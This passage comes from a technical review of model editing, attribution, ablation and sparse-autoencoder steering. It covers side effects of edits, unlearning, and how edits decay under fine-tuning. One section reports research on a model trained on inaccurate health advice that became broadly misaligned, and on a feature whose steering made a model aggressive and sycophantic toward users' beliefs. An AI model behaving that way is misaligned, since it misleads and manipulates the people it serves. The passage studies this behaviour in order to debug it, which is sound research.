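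Cancellation of this kind may be common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the removed output, though they caution that this could be a separate mechanism. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so experiments on GPT-2 may understate how much neighbouring layers interact in other models.

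Rushing and Nanda argue that important components usually still stand out when the model repairs a large part of the damage, because a few components matter far more than the rest. This is consistent with the finding that two heads account for most of the loss of maths ability in Llama-3.1-8B. The argument is less reassuring when the repair is nearly complete, or when an editor needs to know how large the effect of an edit will be.

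### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort interactions by type. They study circuits, the sets of connections between components that a model uses for a task, and treat the connections into a component as a logic gate. At an AND gate the component needs all its inputs, at an OR gate any one is enough, and at an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. In the terms used above, the inputs to these gates are partners, backups and independent components respectively.

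Patching in both directions distinguishes the gates. Corrupting one input of a working AND gate breaks it, but restoring one input of a corrupted AND gate has no effect. For an OR gate, corrupting one input has no effect, but restoring one repairs the gate. Inputs to an ADDER gate have an effect in both directions.

They checked the results on GPT-2 small, using sentences that end in one of two names. For each gate, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. At AND gates, removing one connection changed the probabilities about as much as removing two. At OR gates, removing one changed them very little. At ADDER gates, removing two changed them clearly more than removing one.

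The OR gates almost always joined components that earlier research had found to have the same function, while AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. This is a particular concern for edits, because a set of components chosen for doing the same job is likely to contain more backups than a random set of the same size. Gradient estimates would be little help, because Chen and colleagues found that these estimates miss OR gates completely.

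ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output in all three tasks studied. A sum of scores can represent these gates exactly, which may help explain why linear predictions do so well on average. The number of gates of each type is much less certain. One search method found AND, OR and ADDER connections in nearly equal numbers, while another found far more ADDER connections. The gates also describe connections, whereas an ablation edit switches off a whole component with all its connections.

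### Modelling the interactions

ProxySPEX, the tree-based method of Butler and colleagues, includes interactions in the attribution instead of averaging over them. It works best when large important combinations build on smaller ones. In their tests on words and image patches, dropping one member of a top combination left another important combination over 80% of the time. ProxySPEX turns the fitted trees into a formula with a term for each important combination, then solves an optimisation problem to find the best set to remove or keep.

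In the pruning test where these trees beat a linear fit, Butler and colleagues switched off about half of the candidate heads in each run. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers. Their set-up may have created some of these interactions. After switching off heads, they scaled up the layer's remaining heads to compensate, so removing one head changed what the others contributed.

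A 2026 comparison suggests that an editor may not need to model interactions. Bair and colleagues compared their linear method, which treats interactions as noise, with ProxySPEX at finding five maths heads to ablate in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the heads found by the linear method with 300 runs lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.1 points, while ablating those found by ProxySPEX with 500 runs lowered it by 41.9. On Arithmetic, accuracy fell by 61.2 points with either set.

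This is only weak evidence that interactions don't matter. ProxySPEX was given a tenth of the runs its developers used. Its search was also easier, because it covered only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, while the linear method searched all 1,024. Those three layers contain the two heads that account for most of the damage, and any reasonable method should find two heads that stand out so clearly. We can learn little from this comparison about abilities whose most important heads can compensate for each other, since those heads' scores wouldn't stand out.

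The two studies also set different tasks. Butler and colleagues wanted a model that still works with many heads missing, so the result depended heavily on which remaining heads could compensate for the missing ones. Interactions have less effect when only five heads are removed from an otherwise intact model. A linear fit is probably a sensible first choice for small edits that only need to impair the model, because such edits can succeed even if the fit is somewhat inaccurate.

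### Measuring the chosen edit

The simplest remedy is to make the edit and run the model. This gives the true effect on the examples tested, including every interaction between the ablated components. It takes one run per example, compared with the 100,000 that went into the ResNet-50's scores. COAR-EDIT already does some of this when it tries ablating different numbers of components on held-out data. In the example with partners, one run would show that the drop is 1, not 1.8.

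Once the editor has this measurement, it no longer matters whether the attribution predicted the size of the effect correctly. But the editor still uses the attribution to choose which edits to measure, so a better edit may go untested. In the example with backups, the editor would have no reason to test the pair at the bottom of the ranking.

Measuring again after each ablation helps when two components are partners. Once one is off, the editor sees that ablating the other has no further effect and picks a different component. The greedy search that Bair and colleagues used as a baseline measures again after each ablation, and on all four abilities it did more damage than ablating the five heads that scored worst individually.

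| Ability lost by Llama-3.1-8B | Five worst heads, measured once | Measured again after each ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Code (MBPP) | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

The improvement took five times as many evaluations. Greedy search can still miss backups, because ablating either one alone has no effect, so the search never selects the first one. Finding them requires ablating components together. Testing every pair of filters in the ResNet-50 would take 258 million ablations, but testing every pair from a shortlist of 50 would take only 1,225. Regression scores are more useful than leave-one-out scores for choosing the shortlist because they give backups a small weight instead of zero, provided that the estimates are precise enough to distinguish that weight from zero.

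Measurement also works poorly as a replacement for attribution. As a baseline, Butler and colleagues directly measured 5,000 random sets of heads and kept the one with the best accuracy on 120 questions. The sets that ProxySPEX chose did better on new questions. Random search covers very few of the possible sets, and the best set among thousands is likely to have scored well partly by luck on those 120 questions. An editor who compares many edits therefore needs to measure the best one again on examples not used to choose it.

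## Side effects of edits and what tests for them miss

Running an edited model shows what the edit did, but only for the inputs the editor tried and the outputs they measured. An attribution is likewise limited to the inputs and outputs it was computed for. COAR's scores for one image carry no information about other images, or about outputs that don't affect the margin, such as the order of the less likely labels. Even a perfectly accurate attribution can therefore miss a side effect.

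### Rare side effects

Suppose an edit shifts the margin by 5 on 1% of reference inputs and leaves it unchanged on the other 99%. A shift that large could make many correct answers wrong, but the mean change is only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. An editor who tolerates a mean change of up to 0.1 would accept this edit even after testing every reference input.

If an edit affects 1% of inputs, a random reference set of 50 has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of them. The measured change is then zero, and accurate attributions for those 50 inputs would correctly predict zero. An editor would need about 300 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one affected input, and few editors test that many. Finding no change on 50 random inputs is compatible with an edit that changes the output on as many as 6% of all inputs.

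Shah and colleagues used a reference set of 50 images when they edited the network to correct its prediction on a single image. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 950 had no image in the set. They also checked the edits on the whole validation set, which takes 50,000 runs of the edited network. COAR needs twice as many runs to fit the scores for one image, so it is practical to test an edit on far more images than were used to choose it.

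The test should also report more than the mean, such as the share of inputs whose margin moved by more than 1. It helps to include inputs that resemble the target, because side effects tend to cluster among them, as they did among pen-like objects after the ballpoint-pen correction. A random sample would rarely include such pictures.

### Ripple effects

Editing a fact in a model can fail to update related facts that should change, or alter ones that should not. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change, but its answer about his birthplace should not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects" and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for both kinds of error.

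The benchmark has several thousand edits, with about 19 to 27 questions for each. Some questions test logical consequences of the new fact, some combine it with another fact, and others test facts that should not have changed. Cohen and colleagues tried ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to make the edits) on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%.

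After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5% of questions about logical consequences of the edit and 37.6% of questions about other facts on the same subject that should not have changed. ROME had looked much safer in tests by Meng and colleagues, which used prompts about similar subjects instead of the same one. The results probably differ because ROME ties the new value to the subject's key, so the change is active in every prompt about that subject, including prompts about other facts.

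When ROME edited facts in GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of those edits was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

Most of the 200 ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined on a LLaMA model were new errors. The edited model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, no answer (something like "unknown") in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. The unedited model did 29 points better on average when the prompt began by asking it to imagine that the new fact was true. It could therefore work out many consequences of the fact from the prompt that it could not work out from the edited weights.

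Newer methods and models have the same problem. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. After a single ROME edit, the model gave the new answer 36% of the time and correctly answered 18% of the questions that depend on the new fact. A method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt scored 85% and 42% on the same measures.

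Unlearning can cause the reverse problem by changing related knowledge that should stay the same. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how this effect varies with distance from the target. They took 584 topics from the biology part of WMDP, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and had a language model write about 350,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had treated with eight unlearning methods.

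All eight methods lowered accuracy most on topics near the target. With some methods, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became less related to the target, but with two others it stayed well below the original even on the least related topics. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had found only minimal losses. The models did much better on topics closely related to the WMDP questions than on the questions themselves. The methods therefore removed too little near the target and, in some cases, too much far from it.

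The purpose of an edit determines how much of the nearby damage counts as a side effect. Someone removing knowledge of anthrax weapons may also want to remove some related microbiology, but probably not knowledge of how vaccines work. A curve of damage against distance from the target can represent that choice, unlike a single score for everything outside the target.

### From benchmark answers to free text

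Multiple-choice questions also miss problems that appear only when a model writes freely. Editing benchmarks often use teacher forcing instead of free writing. They feed the model the right answer one token at a time and check whether it predicts each next token, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The test also stops at the length of the right answer and ignores anything the model would have written afterwards.

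In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had got wrong, making each edit separately to the original model. They let each edited model write until it stopped on its own, and had another language model judge the answers. The edits corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, while earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, and a method called GRACE only 1.2%.

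The harder questions explain little of this gap, because results on two established benchmarks also fell sharply under the new procedure:

| Benchmark | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit (new) | 95.6% | 38.9% |

These are averages over all the methods and three models. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time on Llama-3-8B. Changing the stopping point lowered ROME's accuracy from 95.4%, when answers were cut off at the length of the right answer, to 47.8%, when the model wrote until it stopped. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name.

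Some of that drop may not come from editing, since an unedited model can also ramble when the prompt has no instructions on how to answer. With instructions in the prompt, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's success less, from 78.3% to 55.6%. But a test that cuts off the answer still can't detect repetition or contradictions after the cutoff, which are side effects on the same prompt the editor wanted to fix.

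### Loss of general ability

An edit can also damage abilities unrelated to its target. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) used editing methods to make Llama-2-7B forget a tenth of the questions about invented authors that Lee and colleagues also used. They used ROME to replace each answer with the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or a polite evasion.

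The test of forgetting compared the edited model with one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. With "dummy" as the new answer, ROME passed because a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models' relative preference for right and wrong answers (p = 0.12). But the edited model scored 0.15 for general usefulness, compared with 0.61 for the other model. On authors it was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the right ones was 0.09 instead of 0.98. When the new answers were wrong answers or evasions, the edited model produced no output for many prompts.

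None of the four ordinary unlearning methods in the comparison passed the forgetting test, and two of them reduced general usefulness to zero. A method called WISE kept usefulness at about 0.61, but largely because its edits had no effect when the model generated text. A high score for preserved usefulness is therefore uninformative unless the edit also worked.

ROME was built to change one fact, so hundreds of edits are a severe test of it, and the damage they cause is a separate problem from the side effects of a single edit. Evidence on single edits is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that one ROME edit to a reasoning model lowered its accuracy on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3%. But the low starting score makes this a crude measure, and reasoning models may be unusually fragile. Yang and colleagues found only minor effects on unrelated questions after single edits to three models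 that weren't trained to reason at length.

Making several edits doesn't always cause large losses. When Park and Jo edited two diffusion language models with MEMIT, average accuracy on six general tests stayed within 0.5 points of the original in LLaDA and 1.8 points in Dream. But every question in those tests has a one-token answer, so they don't measure whether the models still write longer text well.

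### Scores that hardly respond

The usual score for side effects on other facts may miss even large changes. Suppose an edit changes one person's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test then prompts the edited model for a colleague's workplace. The model passes if it assigns "Illinois" a higher probability than "Massachusetts", even if its most likely answer has become "Paris".

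In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked how sensitive this score is. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. MEMIT penalises changes to the edited layers' output on ordinary text, and they varied the strength of this penalty. They compared the usual score with a simpler one, which is how often the edited and original models have the same most likely next token after a question.

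| Penalty on unrelated changes | Prefers the old answer to the new one | Same next token as before |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% |
| 100 times normal | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Normal | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| A hundredth of normal | 87.1% | 74.1% |

Weakening the penalty by a factor of 10,000 lowered the usual score by 2.6 points but lowered agreement with the original model by 21 points. On ZsRE, editing at the normal penalty raised accuracy on unrelated questions from 38.5% to 43.4%, even though the edited model's next token matched the original model's in fewer than half of cases. Accuracy misses many of these changes partly because Llama 3 gave the expected answer to only about a third of those questions before editing, and the score doesn't change when an edit replaces one wrong answer with another.

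A different next token can be harmless, because the model may have only started the same answer with another word, so an editor would still have to read some of the altered answers to look for damage. The comparison also ignores everything after that token. But Shah and colleagues also define side effects as changes from the original model's output, and accuracy scores can miss most of these changes.

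*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three kinds of test to check for side effects of edits that stop a model from reciting memorized text. It tests other contexts that need the same words as the removed passage, compares the full range of next-token probabilities on random text, and runs general benchmarks. The first test covers the contexts where damage is most likely, and the other two can detect damage nobody expected.

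### Components with several functions

The main explanation for side effects is that one component often does several jobs. The universal heads in the Llama models, which both maths and code depend on, are an extreme case. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes attention heads and neurons as generally polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Switching one off to remove an unwanted function also removes its other functions.

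This may happen because a model has more to represent than it has room for. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores features (such as "French text" or "a person's name") as directions in its activations, and lets the directions overlap so that it can fit in more features than there are dimensions. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

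B = (−½, √3/2)

C = (−½, −√3/2)

Zeroing the first number removes A completely, but it also turns B into (0, √3/2), whose strength along B's original direction is ¾ instead of 1. It weakens C by the same amount. An attribution computed on inputs that contain only A doesn't show this. One computed on inputs with B or C would show the loss, but it wouldn't show how to avoid it, because neither number represents A alone.

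Other explanations focus on the representation as a whole. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted ripple effects mainly come from correlations between facts in the model's internal space. Ren and colleagues argue that edits do disproportionate damage in directions where activations normally vary very little. They measure the change along a direction relative to its usual size:

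relative change = |c| / (σ/√n)

where c is the change caused by the edit, n is the number of inputs, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations in that direction. A change of 0.01 is tiny if the typical size is 1, but ten times the usual signal if the typical size is 0.001. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest and smallest directions differ in size by a factor of more than a million. A single edit often changed many directions by more than their usual size.

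It is less clear whether these distortions cause the damage. The model may use little of the information in the weakest directions, and Ren and colleagues don't assume otherwise. They found a strong correlation between distortion and damage to unrelated facts for ROME (−0.91), but none for AlphaEdit (0.03). They measured the ROME correlation across successive steps of one editing process, so distortion and damage could both have grown simply because there were more edits.

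### Sparse autoencoder features

If the trouble is that heads and neurons do several jobs, editing smaller units with one job each should cause fewer side effects. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to find such units. An SAE is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features:

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. There are many more features than numbers in the activation (64 times as many in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained), but training pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time. An editor can ablate a feature by setting its f to zero, or steer the model by adding more of that feature's v.

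People found these features easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues also scored each feature's effect on the output, using integrated gradients because they are more accurate than plain attribution patching. Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of a small Pythia model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Ablating a few features destroyed the ability, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same damage.

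They used the features to correct a classifier that guesses people's professions from text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. Attribution identified the features that influenced its answers, and a person ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of the ablated features.

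On balanced test data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% after the ablation, and to 93.1% when the classifier was then retrained. Accuracy for the worst-served combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, or 89.0% with retraining. Ablating neurons instead gave only 75.5% overall and 41.5% for the worst group, so smaller units allowed a better correction. Unlike COAR-EDIT, the method relies on a person's judgement instead of examples to separate the unwanted signal from the wanted one.

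These results show that the edit preserved the classifier's ability to recognise professions, which is one important test of side effects, but they don't show how the ablation affected the language model's other abilities. Those effects matter a great deal if the model also has to answer questions, though little if it serves only this classifier.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

Judging features by eye is also risky because people usually label a feature by the text that activates it, which may be a poor guide to the effect of changing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can have effects the activating text wouldn't suggest, and that these effects can vary between inputs or even be the opposite of what was intended.

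OpenAI researchers found a clear example. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and then began to behave badly on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and looked for features that favoured the bad ones. Because a typical SAE at OpenAI has about two million features, they estimated the effect of ablating each one with a gradient:

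δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the model's error on the reply. The score δ is high if the feature is unusually active and makes that reply more likely. They averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the good reply's score from the bad reply's, and steered the model with each of the top 100 features.

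More of the features chosen by attribution changed the bad behaviour than did features chosen because their activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one, and their average effect was larger. This supports using attribution to choose which features to change, though the comparison did not include attributions of differing accuracy.

The researchers repeated the search on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and the same feature ranked first. Steering a normal model with it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. The feature activates most on political argument, so someone who saw only that text might have called it a politics feature, but steering with it makes the model's replies provocative and aggressive. Even this small unit therefore affects at least two behaviours.

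Dupre la Tour and Mossing graded replies for the unwanted behaviour but report no test of how steering affected other abilities. Suppressing this feature might reduce both problems at once, but it might also make the model worse at writing a political speech.

Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs leaves the same question open. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable approximation and maps how features influence one another on a given prompt. Perturbation tests change some features in the original model and check whether others respond as the map predicts. These tests check the explanation for the traced prompt, but a test for side effects would have to make the same change on untraced prompts.

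In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured side effects directly. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, adding one feature's direction at a time while the model processed a range of texts. Duan then measured whether the effect on the output pointed the same way in every text, and how many later features changed noticeably relative to the size of that effect.

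Features differed in how consistent their steering effects were and in how much steering them changed other features. Statistics gathered before steering partly predicted these differences. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how crowded a feature's direction was by its neighbours, as one would expect if overlap causes side effects, but other predictors did better in other models. When Duan used the predictions to choose new features, the ones rated cleanest did better on both measures in GPT-2 small. They were reliably better only on consistency in a small Pythia model, and only on changes to other features in Llama-3.1-8B.

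A change in other features isn't necessarily harmful, since steering can hardly alter a model's output without changing some of them. Tests of the model's abilities are still necessary, and Duan cites earlier work in which steering with SAE features made a model safer but worse at unrelated tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that SAE steering can outperform simple baselines, but a method that better produces the intended effect may not have fewer side effects.

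## Training and further edits after the attribution is made

An attribution describes a model with one particular set of weights. Later training or editing changes those weights, so the attribution scores may no longer predict the effect of ablating a component. This problem arises as soon as someone trains the components that localization identified, because that training changes the model.

### How a task's components move during training

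Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the components behind several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of components and connections that can reproduce the model's answers on a task. Each component is a whole weight matrix, and each attention head or MLP layer has several. To score a connection, they replaced what one component passes to another with its value from a different prompt, and measured how much the model's output changed.

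Their distance measure compares these scores at two points in training:

circuit distance = Σ | effect of connection before − effect of connection after |

The distance is a sum over every connection in the model, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. A distance of zero means every connection matters exactly as much as it did before.

In the main experiments, each model was trained on a target task and also to keep its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The circuits changed on every task, and attention usually changed more than the MLPs. On the induction task, where the model continues a pattern it has already seen, attention changed by 1.65 and the MLPs by 0.84, in the study's units. On a set of factual statements, the changes were 1.15 and 0.46. On a pronoun task, however, the MLPs changed slightly more than attention.

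The movement was about as large when the researchers trained only on examples that the model already answered correctly, so it didn't depend on the model having much to learn. Using 100,000 training examples instead of 500 hardly changed it. But some of the apparent movement in attention may be noise. On the induction task, circuits computed from two random fifths of the data had a rank correlation of 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for the MLPs, so the attention scores were less repeatable to begin with.

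### Training located and random components

The researchers then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B: training all the weights, training 800 components located in the original model, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, training the located components was more accurate than training all the weights, but not much more accurate than training random ones. The improvement probably came from training fewer weights, though without the random control it would have looked like a benefit of localization.

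They also compared the three options for unlearning. In the table, "forgotten" is one minus the accuracy on the task to be forgotten, and "retained" is the accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Components trained | Hazardous biology: forgotten | Hazardous biology: retained | Induction: forgotten | Induction: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
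| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Chen and colleagues argue that localization helps with biology because biology knowledge is mostly in the MLPs, whose circuits change less, so the original localization stays roughly accurate. They think this explains why studies of unlearning and fact editing often report that localization works. The table fits that explanation, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only two tasks, and localized components beat random ones at forgetting by 2 points for biology and 0.3 for induction. Lee and colleagues also studied fact unlearning, and in their main comparison random choice did better than all three localization methods.

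The circuits still changed when the other components were frozen. For biology, the distance in attention was 0.84 when all weights were trainable, 1.05 when only the located components were, and 1.12 when only random components were. A restricted set of components may have to change more to produce the same result.

The researchers suspected that the original map leaves out components that become important only later, so they tried larger sets. Located components did slightly better than random ones at about 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that is nearly 80% of the total. Across all the sizes they tried, arithmetic accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 for located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random ones.

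The best evidence that the original attribution was out of date comes from a test in which the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, located the arithmetic components in the result, and used those locations to choose what to train. This gave substantially higher accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. The method isn't practical, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model before choosing which components to train.

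### Predicting where a task will be

A follow-up by Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tries to predict the later map without the full training run. It starts with a brief trial: one pass through 1% of the data, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. The small change in the weights shows which way training is heading, and the method extends it in the same direction:

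future score ≈ current score + ½ (slope now + slope at the projected end) × projected change in weights

The slope is how fast a component's attribution score changes as the weights change. Nobody knows in advance how far training will move the weights, so the method averages the results for ten distances.

The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic after training. In the first column, the researchers trained only the top-scoring 20% of individual weights. In the second, they gave larger LoRA adapters to the matrices with higher scores.

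| Basis for the choice | Individual weights | Whole matrices |
|---|---|---|
| No localization | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Original model | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| Model after the brief trial | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted final model | 98.8% | 100% |

Here even the original map beat random choice, by 12 and 7 points, which conflicts with the earlier result on arithmetic. The two studies located components differently, and this one trained only on the target task, with no second task to preserve. On logic puzzles, however, the original map was no better than random choice. The 15.7% for ordinary training is suspiciously low. The learning settings were probably wrong for it, so comparisons with that row mean little.

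Most of the improvement comes from the trial run. An editor could therefore train briefly, recompute the scores and then choose the components, without predicting anything. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that the prediction helped more on harder arithmetic, where training has to change the model more.

### Later training can undo an edit

Fine-tuning can also erase an earlier edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef et al., 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Edits usually decayed, though by very different amounts. LoRA training on unrelated commonsense questions lowered the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 from 93.2% to 50.5%. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J only from 99.1% to 98.0%.

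Later training can undo an edit even if it leaves the edited layers unchanged. In a test with 1,000 edits to Llama 2, the success rate fell from 100% to 90.6% after training all layers, to 57.8% after training only the edited layers, and to 60.3% after training only the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. An edit also depends on how later layers respond to its output, so changing those layers can disable it.

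*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) concludes instead that leaving the edited layer out of later training helps preserve the edit. It studied edits made by ROME and by fine-tuning certain layers, whereas AlphaEdit spreads each edit over several layers, which may give later training more ways to disrupt it. Both studies imply that anyone who edits a model should retest the edit after any fine-tuning.

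### Repeated editing

Editing a model many times can damage it even without fine-tuning. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to insert 1,000 false facts into a model, one after another. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and became less accurate about similar subjects. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, made the model lose almost all the facts inserted so far, along with the ability to do simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. GPT-J withstood about 1,400 edits with MEMIT before this happened, and lost about a third as many earlier facts as with ROME.

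Gupta and colleagues attributed the decline to the edited layer's weights drifting so far from their original values that the rest of the model could no longer use the layer's output. For ROME, this explains the gradual decline better than the collapse, because the edits that ruined the model also ruined an unedited copy and changed the weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit. For MEMIT, the edit just before the collapse was harmless on an unedited copy, so the damage must have built up over earlier edits.

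Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, analysed how this build-up happens. They proved limits on how large the edited weights can become after t edits, for three kinds of method:

- If each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in ordinary MEMIT, the limit grows in proportion to t.
- If each edit also tries not to disturb the earlier ones, the limit grows with the logarithm of t.
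- If the total change always equals what one joint calculation for all the edits would give, the limit doesn't grow at all.

These are worst cases, and a layer with a single weight shows how much they differ. Suppose the target change is the same size, r, for every edit, and the penalty for disturbing old knowledge has a strength of 1. After 10,000 edits, the total change is 5,000r with the first method, about 8.8r with the second, and just under r with the third.

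The third method is the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose. It updates the total change so far, Δ, with each new fact:

Δ_new = Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀA⁻¹

Here k is the new fact's key, r is the change in output, relative to the original weights, needed to store the new fact, and Δk is the part of that change that earlier edits already supply. The matrix A summarises the keys of ordinary text and of all the edits so far. Without the term Δk, the formula is that of the second method, which keeps adding changes already partly in place.

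On Llama-3-8B, the usual one-at-a-time versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 edits. With the new rule, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of edits after the first 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. Its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5% over the same period, and its score for unrelated facts fell from 11.3% to 8.8%. The scores for unrelated facts are low partly because they count only exact matches with a listed answer. On Llama 3, even editing methods that leave the weights unchanged scored at most 21.6%.

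The new rule changed the same five layers in every edit. If the earlier methods had collapsed because the location was out of date, controlling the size of the change wouldn't have prevented it. Repeated editing therefore fails mainly because changes accumulate, and recomputing the location wouldn't solve that.

When an edit changes several layers in turn, each change alters the input to later layers, and the guarantee no longer holds. In that setting, Liu and colleagues compared computing each new value the edit writes on the original model with computing it on the current one. Using the current model gave a higher success rate after 10,000 edits, at 93.8% against 89.7% on CounterFact and 98.3% against 88.8% on ZsRE.

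### When to recompute an attribution

An editor who scores a model's components and immediately ablates the chosen ones avoids most of these problems, because the scores estimate the effect of ablations on the current weights and nothing changes those weights in between. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and after the first few the scores no longer describe the current model. Ablations also can't build up the way rewriting edits do, because a weight that is already zero can't drift further.

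A long series of ablations is riskier. Shah and colleagues started from the original network each time they corrected a misclassified photograph. Making 1,000 such corrections to one ResNet-50, with three filters ablated for each, would instead zero up to 3,000 filters, more than twice as many as in COAR's fitting runs. Scores from the original network would then be a poor guide to the last few corrections. Fine-tuning after an ablation could also undo it, by giving the zeroed weights new values or by letting other components take over their function.

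The editor should recompute the attribution after fine-tuning, and after enough edits to change how the remaining components behave. The arithmetic results suggest that scores meant to guide a long training run are better computed after a short trial run.

Since COAR needs so many runs, it makes sense to check first whether the old scores are still accurate. The editor can ablate 100 new random sets of components in the current model and compare the results with the old scores' predictions. With 100 sets, an estimated correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.06. A clear drop from the original correlation means the scores are out of date. Even if the correlation has not dropped, the editor still has to measure the effect of the planned ablation on the current model.
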